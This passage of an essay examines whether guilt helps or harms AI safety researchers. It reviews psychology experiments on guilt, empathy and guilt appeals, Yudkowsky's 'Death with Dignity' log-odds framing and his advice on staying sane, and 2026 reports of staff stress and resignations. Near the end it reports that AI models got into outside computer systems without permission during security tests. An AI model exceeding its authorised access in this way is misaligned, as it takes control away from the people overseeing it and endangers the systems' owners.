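Some cases of guilt are harder to classify. Zhao's *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* discusses Darin Strauss, who at eighteen hit and killed a classmate when her bicycle swerved across two lanes in front of his car. The police found him not at fault, and he did not blame himself, but he felt guilty for decades about having killed someone. Even if Strauss's guilt was fitting, it depended on his having driven the car. A researcher who fails to prevent a disaster that other people cause has no such connection to the deaths.

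Another reader of Cotra's essay thought the disagreement came largely from temperament, and cited the psychologist William James. James distinguished "sick souls", who cannot look away from what is wrong with life, from "healthy minds", who find this morbid, and suggested that the two might need different religions. If guilt likewise helps some people and harms others, its average effect across both groups will be a poor guide for either.

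### Which claims an experiment can test

*Is Guilt a Moral Emotion?* sets out a standard account in which guilt is always about a moral failure and moves people to repair it. Experiments can test whether feeling guilty leads people to make repairs, but not whether they failed morally. For example, a finding that guilt doubled donations to famine relief would not show that people who kept their money had done wrong.

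Cotra thinks her sense of obligation clearly makes her more productive, because she has little natural ambition. Without that obligation, she says, she would not attempt ambitious, frightening things and would have a more relaxed occupation, such as "pilates mom". She adds that the only people she has seen insist that guilt just gets in the way are men.

In her explanation, Cotra credits obligation at least as much as guilt. A person can stay in a demanding job for years because she believes she ought to, and seldom feel guilty because she usually does what she ought to. She may still work partly to avoid feeling guilty. Most of the relevant experiments are less informative about this, because researchers first make people feel guilty and then observe what they do.

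### Making it up to the victim

In an influential 1994 review, the psychologists Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued that guilt's main function is to protect relationships. People feel it most strongly towards those they are close to, and it leads them to apologise, make amends and treat the other person better. They also collected people's written accounts of times when they had hurt somebody. Those who had felt guilty were more likely to report having apologised and changed their behaviour. But people who cared more about the person they had hurt may have both felt guiltier and tried harder to make amends, so these accounts cannot show that guilt caused the change.

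June Tangney, who did much of the research that separates guilt from shame, followed people for longer. In a 2014 study, she and two colleagues gave questionnaires to 476 people who had recently entered jail, and interviewed 332 of them a year after their release. Those who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. People prone to shame who blamed others for their troubles were more likely to reoffend, while shame without such blame seemed to make reoffending less likely.

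A year is long for a study in this field, and the results support the view that guilt can help people behave better. But researchers who measure guilt-proneness tend to count a readiness to make amends as guilt, a practice that Miceli and Castelfranchi criticised. The results also apply better to Cotra's kleptomaniac than to Cotra herself, because a person who is trying not to steal knows at the end of each day whether she has succeeded.

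Guilty people may also help the victim at somebody else's expense. *What Is Moral About Guilt?* (de Hooge, Nelissen and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which participants who felt guilty towards one person divided money or other resources among that person, a third person and themselves. They gave the victim more than other participants did, and they took the extra from the third person's share. The pattern held across several ways of making people feel guilty. For example, someone who would normally divide €30 equally might, when she feels guilty, give the victim €15, keep €10 and leave €5 for the third person.

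For someone who feels guilty about future generations, the third person could be a friend or relative. Tyler Alterman stopped phoning his mother while he was trying to save as many lives as possible. But people may also feel guiltier about someone they can see than about future generations. Guilt could make a researcher busier but less useful if, after letting down a colleague, she spent a week making it up to him and neglected a more important safety test.

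*The exemplary social emotion guilt* (De Hooge, 2012) reports five more experiments, in which somebody other than the guilty person repaired the damage. The guilty people then felt less guilty and became less inclined to help the victim. This is a problem for the theory that guilt is mainly about the relationship, since a stranger's repair does nothing to restore a friendship. In a small field, a researcher who gave up a project might stop feeling guilty once another team had taken it on. She might also relax too soon if she wrongly believed that another team had done so.

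### Helping when it is easy to leave

Daniel Batson's experiments are about distress rather than guilt, but they bear on whether people who help to feel better will keep helping. *Distress and empathy* separates two reactions to seeing someone suffer. A person in personal distress feels alarmed, worried or upset and wants the feeling to stop, while a person who feels empathy is sympathetic or compassionate and seems to want the other person's suffering to stop. Batson calls the second reaction empathic concern, which the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) defines as emotion felt for someone in need.

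In the first experiment in *Is empathic emotion a source of altruistic motivation?* (Batson and four colleagues, 1981), 44 female students watched a young woman called Elaine, who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. They could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told half the students that they could leave after two of the ten rounds, and the other half that they would have to watch all ten. They also told some students that Elaine was very similar to them, which tends to increase empathy, and others that she was very different.

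| Description of Elaine | Offered to help when they could leave | Offered to help when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the student (less empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to the student (more empathy) | 91% | 82% |

When students with less empathy were free to leave, most did. Those with more empathy usually helped whether or not they could leave, since Elaine would still be suffering after they had gone. Each group had only eleven students, so the 18 per cent is two people.

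In a 1983 study, Batson and his colleagues asked participants what they felt instead of trying to control their feelings. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, when people had to keep watching, those who felt mostly distress were more likely to help than those who felt mostly empathy. Distress can therefore be a strong motive to help for someone who cannot get away. The same research suggested that empathy is fragile, since even people who felt mostly empathy became less willing to help if they could leave and the experimenters emphasised how painful the shocks would be.

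Empathic people may also help because they would feel guilty if they walked away. In-Mind's *Altruism* suggests this about soldiers who throw themselves on grenades. In 1988 Batson and his colleagues reported experiments in which they gave some participants a good excuse not to help, such as evidence that most people before them had refused. The excuse should have made it easier to refuse without guilt. It greatly reduced helping among participants with little empathy but had much less effect on those with more, so avoiding guilt was probably not the main reason the empathic ones helped.

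Applied to existential risk, this research favours Soares, because people who work out of concern still have a reason to continue when they find another way to feel better. But guilt is harder to escape than the sight of Elaine. Someone who quits an AI safety job for a pilates studio still knows what she gave up, and she may feel worse at the studio if she believes leaving was wrong.

### Choosing not to know

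A person can also escape guilt by not finding out what her choices do to others. Suppose you can take $6 or $5. The $5 option also gives a stranger $5. The $6 option gives the stranger either $5 or $1, and you can find out which by clicking a button. Some people take the $6 without clicking.

*Guilt drives prosociality across 20 countries* (Molho, Soraperra and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered study of decisions of this general kind, with 7,978 participants. Participants were more generous when they were told the consequences for the other person than when they could avoid finding out. The information had more effect on people more prone to guilt. Whether strangers could observe the decision made almost no difference.

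Linh Vu and colleagues found in a 2023 meta-analysis of similar games that about 40 per cent of participants chose not to know, and that generous choices were about 16 percentage points less common when people had that option.

Information might make people more generous through sympathy as well as guilt, though the stronger effect on guilt-prone people suggests that guilt plays a part. The results support Cotra's defence in that people who foresee guilt behave better when they have to face the facts, but foreseeing guilt also gives them a reason to avoid the facts. A researcher who would feel terrible about having wasted two years might put off the experiment that would show whether he has. Meanwhile, he could work long hours and sincerely report that guilt keeps him productive.

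Molho cautions that being observed may matter much more when the observers can affect a person's reputation later. In AI safety, the observers may be colleagues who decide on that person's next job or grant, so it would be easy to mistake fear of their opinion for guilt.

### How much guilt appeals achieve

A guilt appeal is a message that tries to make people feel guilty so that they will do something, such as a charity's request for money beside a photograph of a hungry child. *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023) combined 26 studies, with 7,512 participants, that compared guilt with a neutral condition. The average effect was g = 0.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.28), where g is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals' scores vary.

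For actual behaviour, g was 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a guilt appeal did more than about 56 per cent of the people who saw none, compared with 50 per cent if the appeal had no effect.

The effects also varied widely. Peng and colleagues estimated a variance of 0.24 between the true effects, a standard deviation of about 0.49. If the effects follow a bell curve centred on 0.19, roughly 35 per cent of them are below zero, meaning the appeal worsened the outcome the study measured.

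| Feature of the study | Average effect (g) | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed the audience for the suffering | 0.08 | 12 |
| Only described the suffering | 0.36 | 14 |
| Recommended a way to make amends | 0.22 | 23 |
| Recommended nothing | −0.20 | 3 |
| Measured the effect immediately | 0.21 | 23 |
| Measured it within a week | 0.13 | 2 |
| Measured it after more than a week | −0.03 | 1 |
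| Published | 0.22 | 22 |
| Unpublished, such as a thesis | 0.01 | 4 |

The figures on blame count against Harry's way of motivating Hermione. Appeals that told people they were responsible had hardly any effect, though the difference from appeals that didn't was only marginally significant once the analysis allowed for other features. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* says guilt worked better when it appealed to a general desire to improve society, which the researchers call existential guilt. This somewhat resembles the duty Cotra describes, since she does not think she caused the world's problems.

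It is less clear that guilt persuaded people, since a description of suffering can also make them sad or sympathetic. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), an earlier meta-analysis by Monique Turner and Stephen Rains, found that stronger appeals made people feel guiltier (a correlation of 0.29) and also angrier (0.24). But the appeals that produced the most guilt did not change attitudes or intentions more than the others.

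Peng and colleagues ran several formal tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive results, and found no sign of it, but the four unpublished studies averaged close to zero, which is a reason to be less confident in that finding. The choice of studies can also change the result. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* combined eight studies with 2,061 participants and found a correlation of 0.49, equivalent to a g of about 1.1. Peng and colleagues object that several of those eight studies were not designed to make anyone feel guilty. Their own average for health messages was −0.01, from only two studies.

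In older experiments, people actually did something wrong, or believed they had, before someone asked them for a favour. Two meta-analyses of these experiments found correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 between wrongdoing and agreeing to the request, equivalent to a g of just over 0.5. That is about three times the effect of a guilt appeal. Peng and colleagues warn that guilt may not be the reason people who have done wrong agree.

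### When there is nothing to repair

In most of this research, people felt guilty about something specific that had harmed someone they could identify, and they could do something about it within minutes. Some failures in an AI safety job are similar. A researcher who forgot to check a colleague's test knows what she did and whom she let down, and she can check the test that afternoon. Peng and colleagues cite a workplace study in which employees who felt guilty about behaving badly became more likely to help others. This kind of guilt probably does some good, at least for a while, and it may be much of what Cotra means when she says she feels guilty about her failures.

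Guilt about not doing enough to prevent extinction is very different. *Things I didn't feel that guilty about*, a forum post about life since joining effective altruism, lists guilt about wanting a child, burning out, and still feeling guilty after reading Soares's series. None of these has an obvious victim, and it is unclear how the writer could make amends. The guilt appeals that recommended no way to make amends seemed to backfire, although three studies are too few to rely on. In de Hooge's experiments, guilt faded once somebody had repaired the damage, but nobody can completely remove the risk of global catastrophe. Someone who feels guilty about that risk might work hard for decades or become too miserable to work, and short experiments cannot show which is more likely.

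Only one of the 26 studies Peng and colleagues combined measured outcomes after more than a week, and it found no effect. This does not show that Cotra's guilt will wear off, because people see a guilt appeal once, while someone who believes she has a duty can remind herself of it every day.

The experiments on donations and favours also don't measure the quality of anyone's research. Suppose guilt makes a researcher work 50 hours a week instead of 45, but also makes her too anxious to try risky ideas, so that she achieves 10 per cent less per hour. Her total output is then the same as before (50 × 0.9 = 45). She could still believe that guilt had made her more productive, because hours are easier to count than good ideas.

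The largest benefit Cotra claims is that a sense of obligation led her to do this work at all. If she is right, it has added thousands of hours of work on AI risk, which could outweigh a considerable loss of productivity in each hour. She may be wrong about what she would otherwise have done, but her critics know even less. A diary study could follow AI safety researchers for a year and compare what they accomplished after guilty weeks and after calmer ones, but it would miss everyone who never entered the field because they did not feel obliged to.

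## Yudkowsky's advice for work that will probably fail

A sense of duty brought Ajeya Cotra into AI safety despite her lack of natural ambition, but duty may not keep a person going once she expects the work to fail. Suppose a researcher thinks humanity has a 1 per cent chance of surviving advanced AI, and that the best project available to her would raise this to 2 per cent. If survival is the only measure of success, she will almost certainly fail. If she also agrees with Harry that any failure is her fault, she should expect to end up guilty.

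People who expect their work to fail often don't do it, and instead lie in bed depressed or take a well-paid technology job and enjoy the money, according to a short LessWrong post, *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds*. The post describes three ways to avoid this. A person can change her psychology so that long odds stop discouraging her, which would be ideal but is very hard. She can change her beliefs by persuading herself that her plan will probably work. Or she can change her goal to something she can make progress towards, which is what Yudkowsky proposed in April 2022.

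### Death with dignity

On April Fool's Day, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post whose title announced "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that only the title and a closing exchange about April Fool's Day were jokes. Not everyone at MIRI was as pessimistic. In a survey a year earlier, five of its researchers gave estimates of the danger ranging from 66 to 98 per cent.

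One of his examples was Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks. Yudkowsky thought this research would at best let somebody at an AI company warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected that the managers would find reasons to carry on and everyone would die, but he considered this a more dignified end than if nobody had tried to produce a warning. He felt the same about MIRI's failed research, because without it people would have died wondering whether a serious attempt might have been enough.

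He defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 1 per cent chance of survival means odds of 1 to 99. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio:

log odds = log₂(p ÷ (1 − p))

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and doubling the odds adds exactly one bit. Going from 1 to 2 per cent therefore adds

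log₂(2/98) − log₂(1/99) ≈ −5.615 + 6.629 ≈ 1.01 bits,

while going from 50 to 51 per cent adds only

log₂(51/49) − log₂(50/50) ≈ 0.06 bits.

*Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) describes log-odds as stretching out probabilities near zero and one, where small differences can matter a great deal.

| Chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 bits |
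| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 bits |
| 10% to 11% | 1 | 0.15 bits |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 bits |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 bits |

Each of the four one-percentage-point changes is worth the same in expected lives, about 80 million of the people now alive. The logarithmic scale mainly affects how progress feels. Speyer's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for the rationalist community's midwinter gathering, compares the problem to underflow, a fault in which a computer rounds a very small number down to zero. People may likewise round a tiny chance of survival down to zero, and then see no difference between doubling it and doing nothing. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the chance adds one bit, however small it was to begin with.

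Counting in bits also shows how contributions can build on each other. If seven projects each double the odds of survival, odds of 1 to 99 become 128 to 99, or a 56 per cent chance. The first doubling adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, so a researcher's work may be worth far more if other people succeed too. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean survival, but told readers not to get their hopes up, because he expected only a few such projects and plenty of bad news.

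The measure can also help people who disagree about the danger to agree about the value of a project. One LessWrong commenter imagined research that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, and guessed that it might move Yudkowsky's from 99 to 98 per cent. The first change halves the risk and the second lowers it only slightly, but they come to 1.2 and 1.0 bits, so the two men would largely agree about how much the research had helped.

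Log odds are much less motivating for a person with an ordinary career. If her working life raises the chance of survival by one in a million, starting from 1 per cent, she adds about 0.00015 bits. That is 25 times what she would add starting from 50 per cent, but probably still too little to motivate her.

### Gambles and effort

Another commenter showed that using log odds to choose between gambles can lead to bad choices. Suppose one plan gives humanity a known 0.5 per cent chance of survival. A second plan is equally likely to give a 0.1 per cent chance or a 1 per cent chance, which averages 0.55 per cent. The second plan is better for survival, but its average log odds are lower by about 0.7 bits. Someone who scored herself by log odds might even avoid finding out which of the two chances was the real one, despite the post's advice to face the truth, because learning the answer would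 lower her expected score.

Yudkowsky apparently replied that dignity is a guide for the short term. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should not stake everything on a 51 per cent chance of doubling her money, because losing would leave her with nothing to bet later. In the long run, people should aim for the highest actual probability of survival. This answers the objection, but people then have to know when to stop using dignity as a measure.

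Yudkowsky himself used ordinary probability to decide how hard to work. He had fought hardest when he thought humanity's chances were around 50 per cent, and he had burned himself out to some degree but did not regret it. One extra bit, which doubles the odds, would have raised the chance from 50 to 67 per cent, while at 1 per cent it adds only about one percentage point. By 2022 he thought he could try a little less hard and be kinder to himself.

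### Why he warned against desperate measures

A person who expects to fail may reason that everyone will die if her plan doesn't work, so she may as well assume that it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people seldom stop at one such assumption. If she makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 per cent chance of being true, she is planning for a world that has less than a 1 per cent chance of being real (0.2³ = 0.008). He thought that if humanity did survive, it would be through a stroke of luck nobody had predicted, and that only people who had kept their resources and still saw their situation accurately would be able to use it.

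The same reasoning can excuse breaking moral rules. Suppose a campaigner exaggerates her chances of success to raise money. Donors who find out will not believe her later, when a real opportunity appears and she needs them to act quickly. Yudkowsky argued that desperate acts do this sort of harm and still save nobody, so the person gives up her ethics for nothing. He thought that asking whether an act was dignified gave the same answer as a careful calculation, but faster. He considered this especially useful for people who are bad at foreseeing indirect consequences, and he advised them not to calculate at all.

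Yudkowsky's argument is less effective against somebody more hopeful. If a lie would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 60 per cent, it would achieve a great deal, and he allowed that there might be something to argue about if the world were really going to be saved. Dissuading her would take his older argument, from 2008, that people easily fool themselves about when breaking a rule will help.

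### What critics said about morale

Readers disagreed sharply about whether the post would help anyone keep working. In one of the most combative replies, a reader called the new goal tantamount to giving up and doubted that he would fight nearly as hard for dignity as for survival. Another reader said the post had brought them to tears, and a third planned to go drinking. A computer science student at MIT, who had been choosing a career along with two friends, wrote that the post had convinced two of the three not to work on AI safety. Somebody answered that many people in the field disagreed with Yudkowsky and considered him wildly overconfident. But one reader said the post had finally persuaded them to try to solve alignment, because they could no longer assume that the experts would.

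These reactions come from people who chose to comment, and nobody seems to have measured how many researchers the post encouraged or drove away. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, LessWrong user landfish reported that Yudkowsky's constant talk of plans failing had hurt a leading alignment researcher's motivation. This is second-hand evidence about one person, though one leading researcher can matter in a small field.

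Landfish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy and objected mainly to the name. An internet search for "dying with dignity" brings up terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives, which landfish did not find inspiring. Landfish took the proposed replacement from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still save her, called her "outs", and plays to win as if she will draw one, even though she knows she will probably lose.

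Critics of this version pointed out that a card player knows what is in her deck, whereas an AI researcher may mistake a hopeless plan for an out, or ruin somebody else's better plan without noticing. One commenter added that enormously damaging plans are much easier to find than plans that solve the problem, so a few reckless people would be enough to outweigh the benefit to everyone else. He thought that "dignity" suggested more caution. The two slogans probably suit different people, since this one guards against despair and "dignity" guards against recklessness.

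The speaker in Secular Solstice's *Dying Outside Part 2* hates the phrase and officially agrees with experts who think humanity's chances are fairly good, but admits that the phrase tends to clear the mind.

MIRI later put its own effort into a different out, government policy. Its April newsletter (MIRI, 2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development. A commenter had urged this change in 2022, estimating that policy had a better than even chance of working if people tried it seriously. MIRI did not claim odds nearly that high, but its change of direction shows that despair about one approach need not extend to the others.

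### Refusing to go mad

Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025) gives a longer answer than they usually get and describes three things he does.

Yudkowsky refuses to behave like a stock character. He considers going mad as the world ends a dull trope. At about nine, he decided that being a clever child did not mean he had to turn into Raistlin Majere, a bitter wizard from a series of fantasy novels. He also sees the tortured prophet that journalists hope to meet as a badly written part that he can turn down.

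Yudkowsky also refuses to make the end of the world about himself. Long before modern AI, he met someone who believed they were about to build a machine as intelligent as a person. After talking to him, they began agonising over how they had nearly destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near doing so, but what made Yudkowsky roll his eyes was that they had found a new way to make the story about themselves. Even if they had come close, the danger to everyone else would have been what mattered. He thinks President Truman was right to be angry when Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, came to him to express remorse.

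Yudkowsky had reason for regret himself, because he spent his teenage years trying to speed up the development of self-improving AI. He says he reviewed what he had done wrong and changed how he worked, and that some of the lessons went into his essays on rationality. He did not make a show of repentance, because he had work to do on the danger from AI.

This is good advice for someone whose guilt has turned into rumination. But guilt can also direct attention to other people. In de Hooge's experiments, guilty participants gave more to the person they had wronged. Suppose a researcher publishes a method that turns out to help companies build more dangerous AI. She makes herself the subject if she spends a month telling her friends how terrible she feels, but not if the same feeling makes her warn her colleagues the next morning. Truman is also a doubtful model. One reader quoted his complaint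 that Oppenheimer had less than half as much blood on his hands as Truman did, and another suggested that Truman was the one making the bombs about himself.

The last method is simply to decide to stay sane. Yudkowsky explains it with a trick he occasionally uses to get out of bed. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds, puts that image where his mind keeps its plans for movement, and lets it happen. The image feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan he can change. He thinks some people break down under stress partly because they have told themselves that breaking down would be natural, so he leaves that reaction out of his plans. He does not apply this to all suffering, since touching a hot stove hurts regardless of what a person expects, and he says that people with a chemical problem in the brain may need medication.

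Yudkowsky repeatedly says he doubts that this advice will work for others. He wrote it down only because Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, asked him to, and he expects almost nobody to recognise the mental act he is describing. Arnold replied that he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about existential risk, and that it had helped to hear that he could choose not to be. Another reader had once asked a friend with anorexia whether she had considered not being anorexic. Two weeks later she thanked him for helping to cure her, though he still thinks such advice would be useless to more than 95 per cent of people in her position.

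One anxious reader had trouble sleeping, for reasons that had little to do with drama. He had been reading "The Precipice", Toby Ord's book about existential risk, before bed, but did not connect the two until his girlfriend suggested it. He stopped reading the book and slept well again, and he did not need to make a decision about his sanity to do it.

### Knowing what to do instead

Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong writer, thought the essay left out half the problem, because staying sane requires knowing what to do as well as what to avoid. He argued that if the world is about to end, people may no longer know what a sane response would be. For example, someone who finds meaning in the hope of leaving a mark on the world needs another reason to get up in the morning if the world won't last.

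The reply, again apparently from Yudkowsky, was a base plan: "Stay still, die quietly." This is already better than going crazy, and anyone who thinks of a better plan can replace it. It is quite sensible as a minimum, because a frightened person who stays still at least does no damage, but it gives Sotala's imagined person no reason to get up. Another commenter added that staying sane means continuing to learn from the situation, and that contempt for journalists could make Yudkowsky miss one who was sincerely offering to help.

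*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, published on LessWrong in 2025, tries to supply what Sotala found missing. Its author had written a quick guide in April 2022, which advised people to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves, and not act rashly or alone. Three years later he thought this advice was sound but did not cover how to live with the expectation of losing everything. He compares that to having a terminally ill relative, except that he and everyone he loves have the illness. He had recently become a father, and did not know whether his daughter would live to be a teenager.

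Yudkowsky declines to play a distressed character, while the Slow Guide tells readers to expect distress and make room for it. This method comes from acceptance and commitment therapy, in which people learn to let painful feelings be present without struggling against them and to act on their values anyway. Its author accepts his grief but not the situation that causes it. He is willing to change a feeling by correcting a false belief or improving the world, but not by deceiving himself or filling his days with distractions. Soares similarly wants people to look directly at a "dark world" in which nobody is guaranteed to rescue them.

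He also thinks people should go on pursuing whatever is good. Some of that good lies in the future, and working on AI risk is a way to help bring it about. The rest is available now, in meals, music and time with his daughter. He compares giving that up to burning your last thousand dollars after losing the other $999,000 in a fire. Like Yudkowsky, he would sacrifice less of the present when the chances of success are very low than when extra work could make a large difference. But he doesn't think a good person would retire to the countryside, because he cannot rule out a 3 or 5 per cent chance that things will go well. He describes his work as creating space for miracles.

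He finds uncertainty one of the hardest parts. He feels tempted to raise his estimate of doom, because certainty would be more comfortable and bad news would hurt less. Yudkowsky's post warns against false hope, but a person can also use despair to avoid thinking.

The author calls himself a "looker" and suspects that he looks at the danger more than is good for him. An anxious reader should probably not copy this. The man who stopped reading "The Precipice" at night was not deceiving himself, and he could still think about the risk during the day. For people who cannot think about anything else, the guide recommends exposure with response prevention, the standard treatment for OCD.

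### Is it still always your fault?

Yudkowsky's later advice keeps most of what Harry tells Hermione about planning. A plan's value in log odds depends on how much it helps, not on how hard the person works on it. Someone who assumes her plan will succeed because the alternative is unbearable is making the kind of excuse Harry rejects.

Harry's claim about blame is much harder to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice. Suppose the researcher raises humanity's chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent, and everyone still dies. Harry would say the deaths were her fault. According to the 2022 post, she has earned humanity one bit of dignity, and Yudkowsky adds that anyone who earns humanity one point earns a hundred for herself. The 2025 essay conflicts with Harry's rule even more directly, because a person who believes that whatever happens is her fault puts herself at the centre of every disaster.

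Yudkowsky may not have changed his mind, since Harry never simply spoke for him. A person could also coherently take full responsibility for an outcome while planning, then judge herself afterwards only by what she added. But she would have to give up the words "always your fault".

Dignity can still become another score to worry about. A scrupulous researcher might lie awake wondering how many bits she had earned that day, with no way to find out. Yudkowsky can be kind to himself because he believes he has already earned a lot of dignity, so his example is little help to someone who thinks she has earned none.

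His way of admitting a failure may be more useful to her. In the 2022 post, an imaginary questioner says that some of his fans don't seem safe to be around as the world ends. Yudkowsky answers, without saying he feels guilty, that he failed to teach them what he knows and would have warned them not to try if he had understood this at the time.

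## Stress and resignations among AI safety staff in 2026

By September 2026 AI organisations had to deal with strain among their staff, although Yudkowsky describes staying sane as something each person does alone. On 22 September the Financial Times reported that people at leading AI companies and institutes were increasingly suffering from the pressure of working on systems they feared could seriously harm society. Its main example was the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, some of them before release.

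### Sick leave at the UK AI Security Institute

Unnamed sources told the newspaper that several of the institute's employees had gone on sick leave because of stress and were receiving psychological help. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news site Babel, another four people described how tight deadlines for testing models were affecting staff. The Russian news agency Prime reports that the four also mentioned anxiety about how fast the technology was spreading and how capable it was becoming. They said morale had fallen and people were tired.

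The four were explaining the mood at the institute, so their account does not show why any particular person went on leave. "Several" is also hard to interpret without knowing how many people work there. Four absences for stress would be alarming in a team of twenty but fairly ordinary in an organisation of several hundred.

The Russian newspaper Kommersant, drawing on the same article, reports that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly complained of similar problems. It also reports that many researchers had resigned, citing moral exhaustion, psychological strain or doubts about whether their work was safe.

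One former institute employee told the Financial Times that believing you are working on the most important problem in the world can lead to a very stressful and sometimes toxic culture and management style. This is one person's opinion, but private accounts of guilt tend to miss this pressure from the workplace. A manager who thinks that human survival may depend on Friday's test will feel entitled to ask the team to work through the weekend, and a tester who agrees with him will find it hard to refuse. She may feel great pressure without ever having believed, as Harry does, that everything is her fault. David Africa's researcher, by contrast, was testing models alone at two in the morning because of pressure he put on himself.

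### Overwork, fear and responsibility

The Financial Times report covers several causes of strain, which call for different remedies. The simplest is the test schedule: a tester with two weeks to do a month's work will get tired whatever she believes about extinction, and she needs more time or more colleagues. In its own commentary, Kommersant blames competition, which pushes companies to release models quickly and leaves testers less time to check them. It adds that when experienced testers leave or take long absences, independent testing declines just when it is most needed. Their remaining colleagues presumably have even more to do.

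Some of the work is also unpleasant in itself. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, discusses the mental health of red-teamers, who try to get harmful output from a model so that its makers can prevent it. Red-teamers often pretend to be malicious users. One might spend a morning posing as a man who wants to poison his family and reading the model's replies, which could be upsetting even for someone who is sure the work does good.

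Fear of the technology is a different problem. A former institute employee told the Financial Times that specialists in cybersecurity and biochemistry were especially worried by the latest jump in what models can do, including designing viruses unlike any found in nature. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic also both disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems without permission during security tests, which gave people reason to worry about losing control of AI.

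A person can be frightened by the dangers of AI without feeling responsible for them, and reassurance may not help. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement website ClearerThinking.org, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that therapists often ask anxious patients to weigh the evidence for their fears. That works well for someone who thinks a friend dislikes him because she has not answered a text, but badly for people who have studied the evidence about AI for years and still think the danger is real.

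Only the doubts about whether one's own work is safe clearly concern personal responsibility, and these can take two forms. An engineer at an AI company who fears that she is helping to build something dangerous can stop helping by resigning. A tester at the institute may fear that he will miss a fault and people will die. If he believes that he ought to prevent whatever he can, resigning would not relieve that fear, because the model would still come out and he would not be there to test it. He would be better off with a second tester and a manager who accepts that some faults will get through.

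### How many people feel guilty?

Greenberg's team had tried to measure such problems a few months before the Financial Times report by surveying people who worked on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes popular among effective altruists. Greenberg discussed the results with the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez, in June 2026. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were between 25 and 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

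| Problem or effect | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough for the job) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Effectiveness at least moderately reduced | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

The typical respondent chose six problems from the list, though very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression. Guilt was common, but so were several problems that have little to do with morality, such as trouble switching off and worry about not being good enough. A junior lawyer or a new surgeon could easily have the same problems.

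The 2021 survey of effective altruists left guilt off its list, so the figure of 56 per cent is useful, but it is very imprecise. If 80 people answered that question, the true share could be from about 45 to 67 per cent, even if they were a random sample. They were probably no more random than the volunteers in the earlier mental health surveys. The results also combine AI safety with other causes, such as farm animal welfare, so they don't show how common guilt is among AI researchers.

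Young researchers in other fields also report similar problems. In a 2020 survey by the journal Nature, 51 per cent of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of mental health concerns related to their work. The questions differ too much for a close comparison, but the figure of 45 per cent among people who work on global catastrophes does not suggest that they leave because of the subject alone.

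Some people in the field think that insecure jobs and competition for status explain much of the strain. Newcomers often spend a few months on a fellowship and then have to compete for the next one. Others reply that AI safety is relatively well funded, and that thinking about extinction every day must also be stressful. Both explanations could apply to the same person, since someone whose fellowship ends in six weeks may stay late both because she is afraid for humanity and because she needs a reference.

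Rodriguez noticed a similar mixture of motives in herself. She had thought she found it hard to rest only because of the good she could be doing. On reflection, she realized she also wanted people to admire her for working hard and her manager to think well of her. Greenberg suggested that people in such communities may compete to work the hardest, even to a point that nobody admires.

### Mrinank Sharma's resignation

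The accounts given by people who resigned publicly in 2026 are better evidence of what they felt responsible for than a general report about stress. Mrinank Sharma, who joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team, announced on X on 9 February 2026 that it was his last day and posted the letter he had shared with his colleagues. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reproduces the announcement.

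Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or biological weapons. He thought that "our wisdom must grow in equal measure to our capacity to affect the world". In the letter, as quoted by The New Indian Express, he said he had repeatedly seen at Anthropic "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". He said pressures within organisations and in society often make it hard to put first what matters most. He planned to write, devote himself to what he called courageous speech, and perhaps take a degree in poetry.

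CNN (2026) noted that he gave no explicit reason for leaving, and Anthropic corrected some reports' descriptions of his role. His letter is mostly about whether people, including himself, act on their values. He did not write that he had to make sure AI turned out well, or that he had failed to. His concern is closer to what Bernard Williams called integrity, which means acting from one's own commitments.

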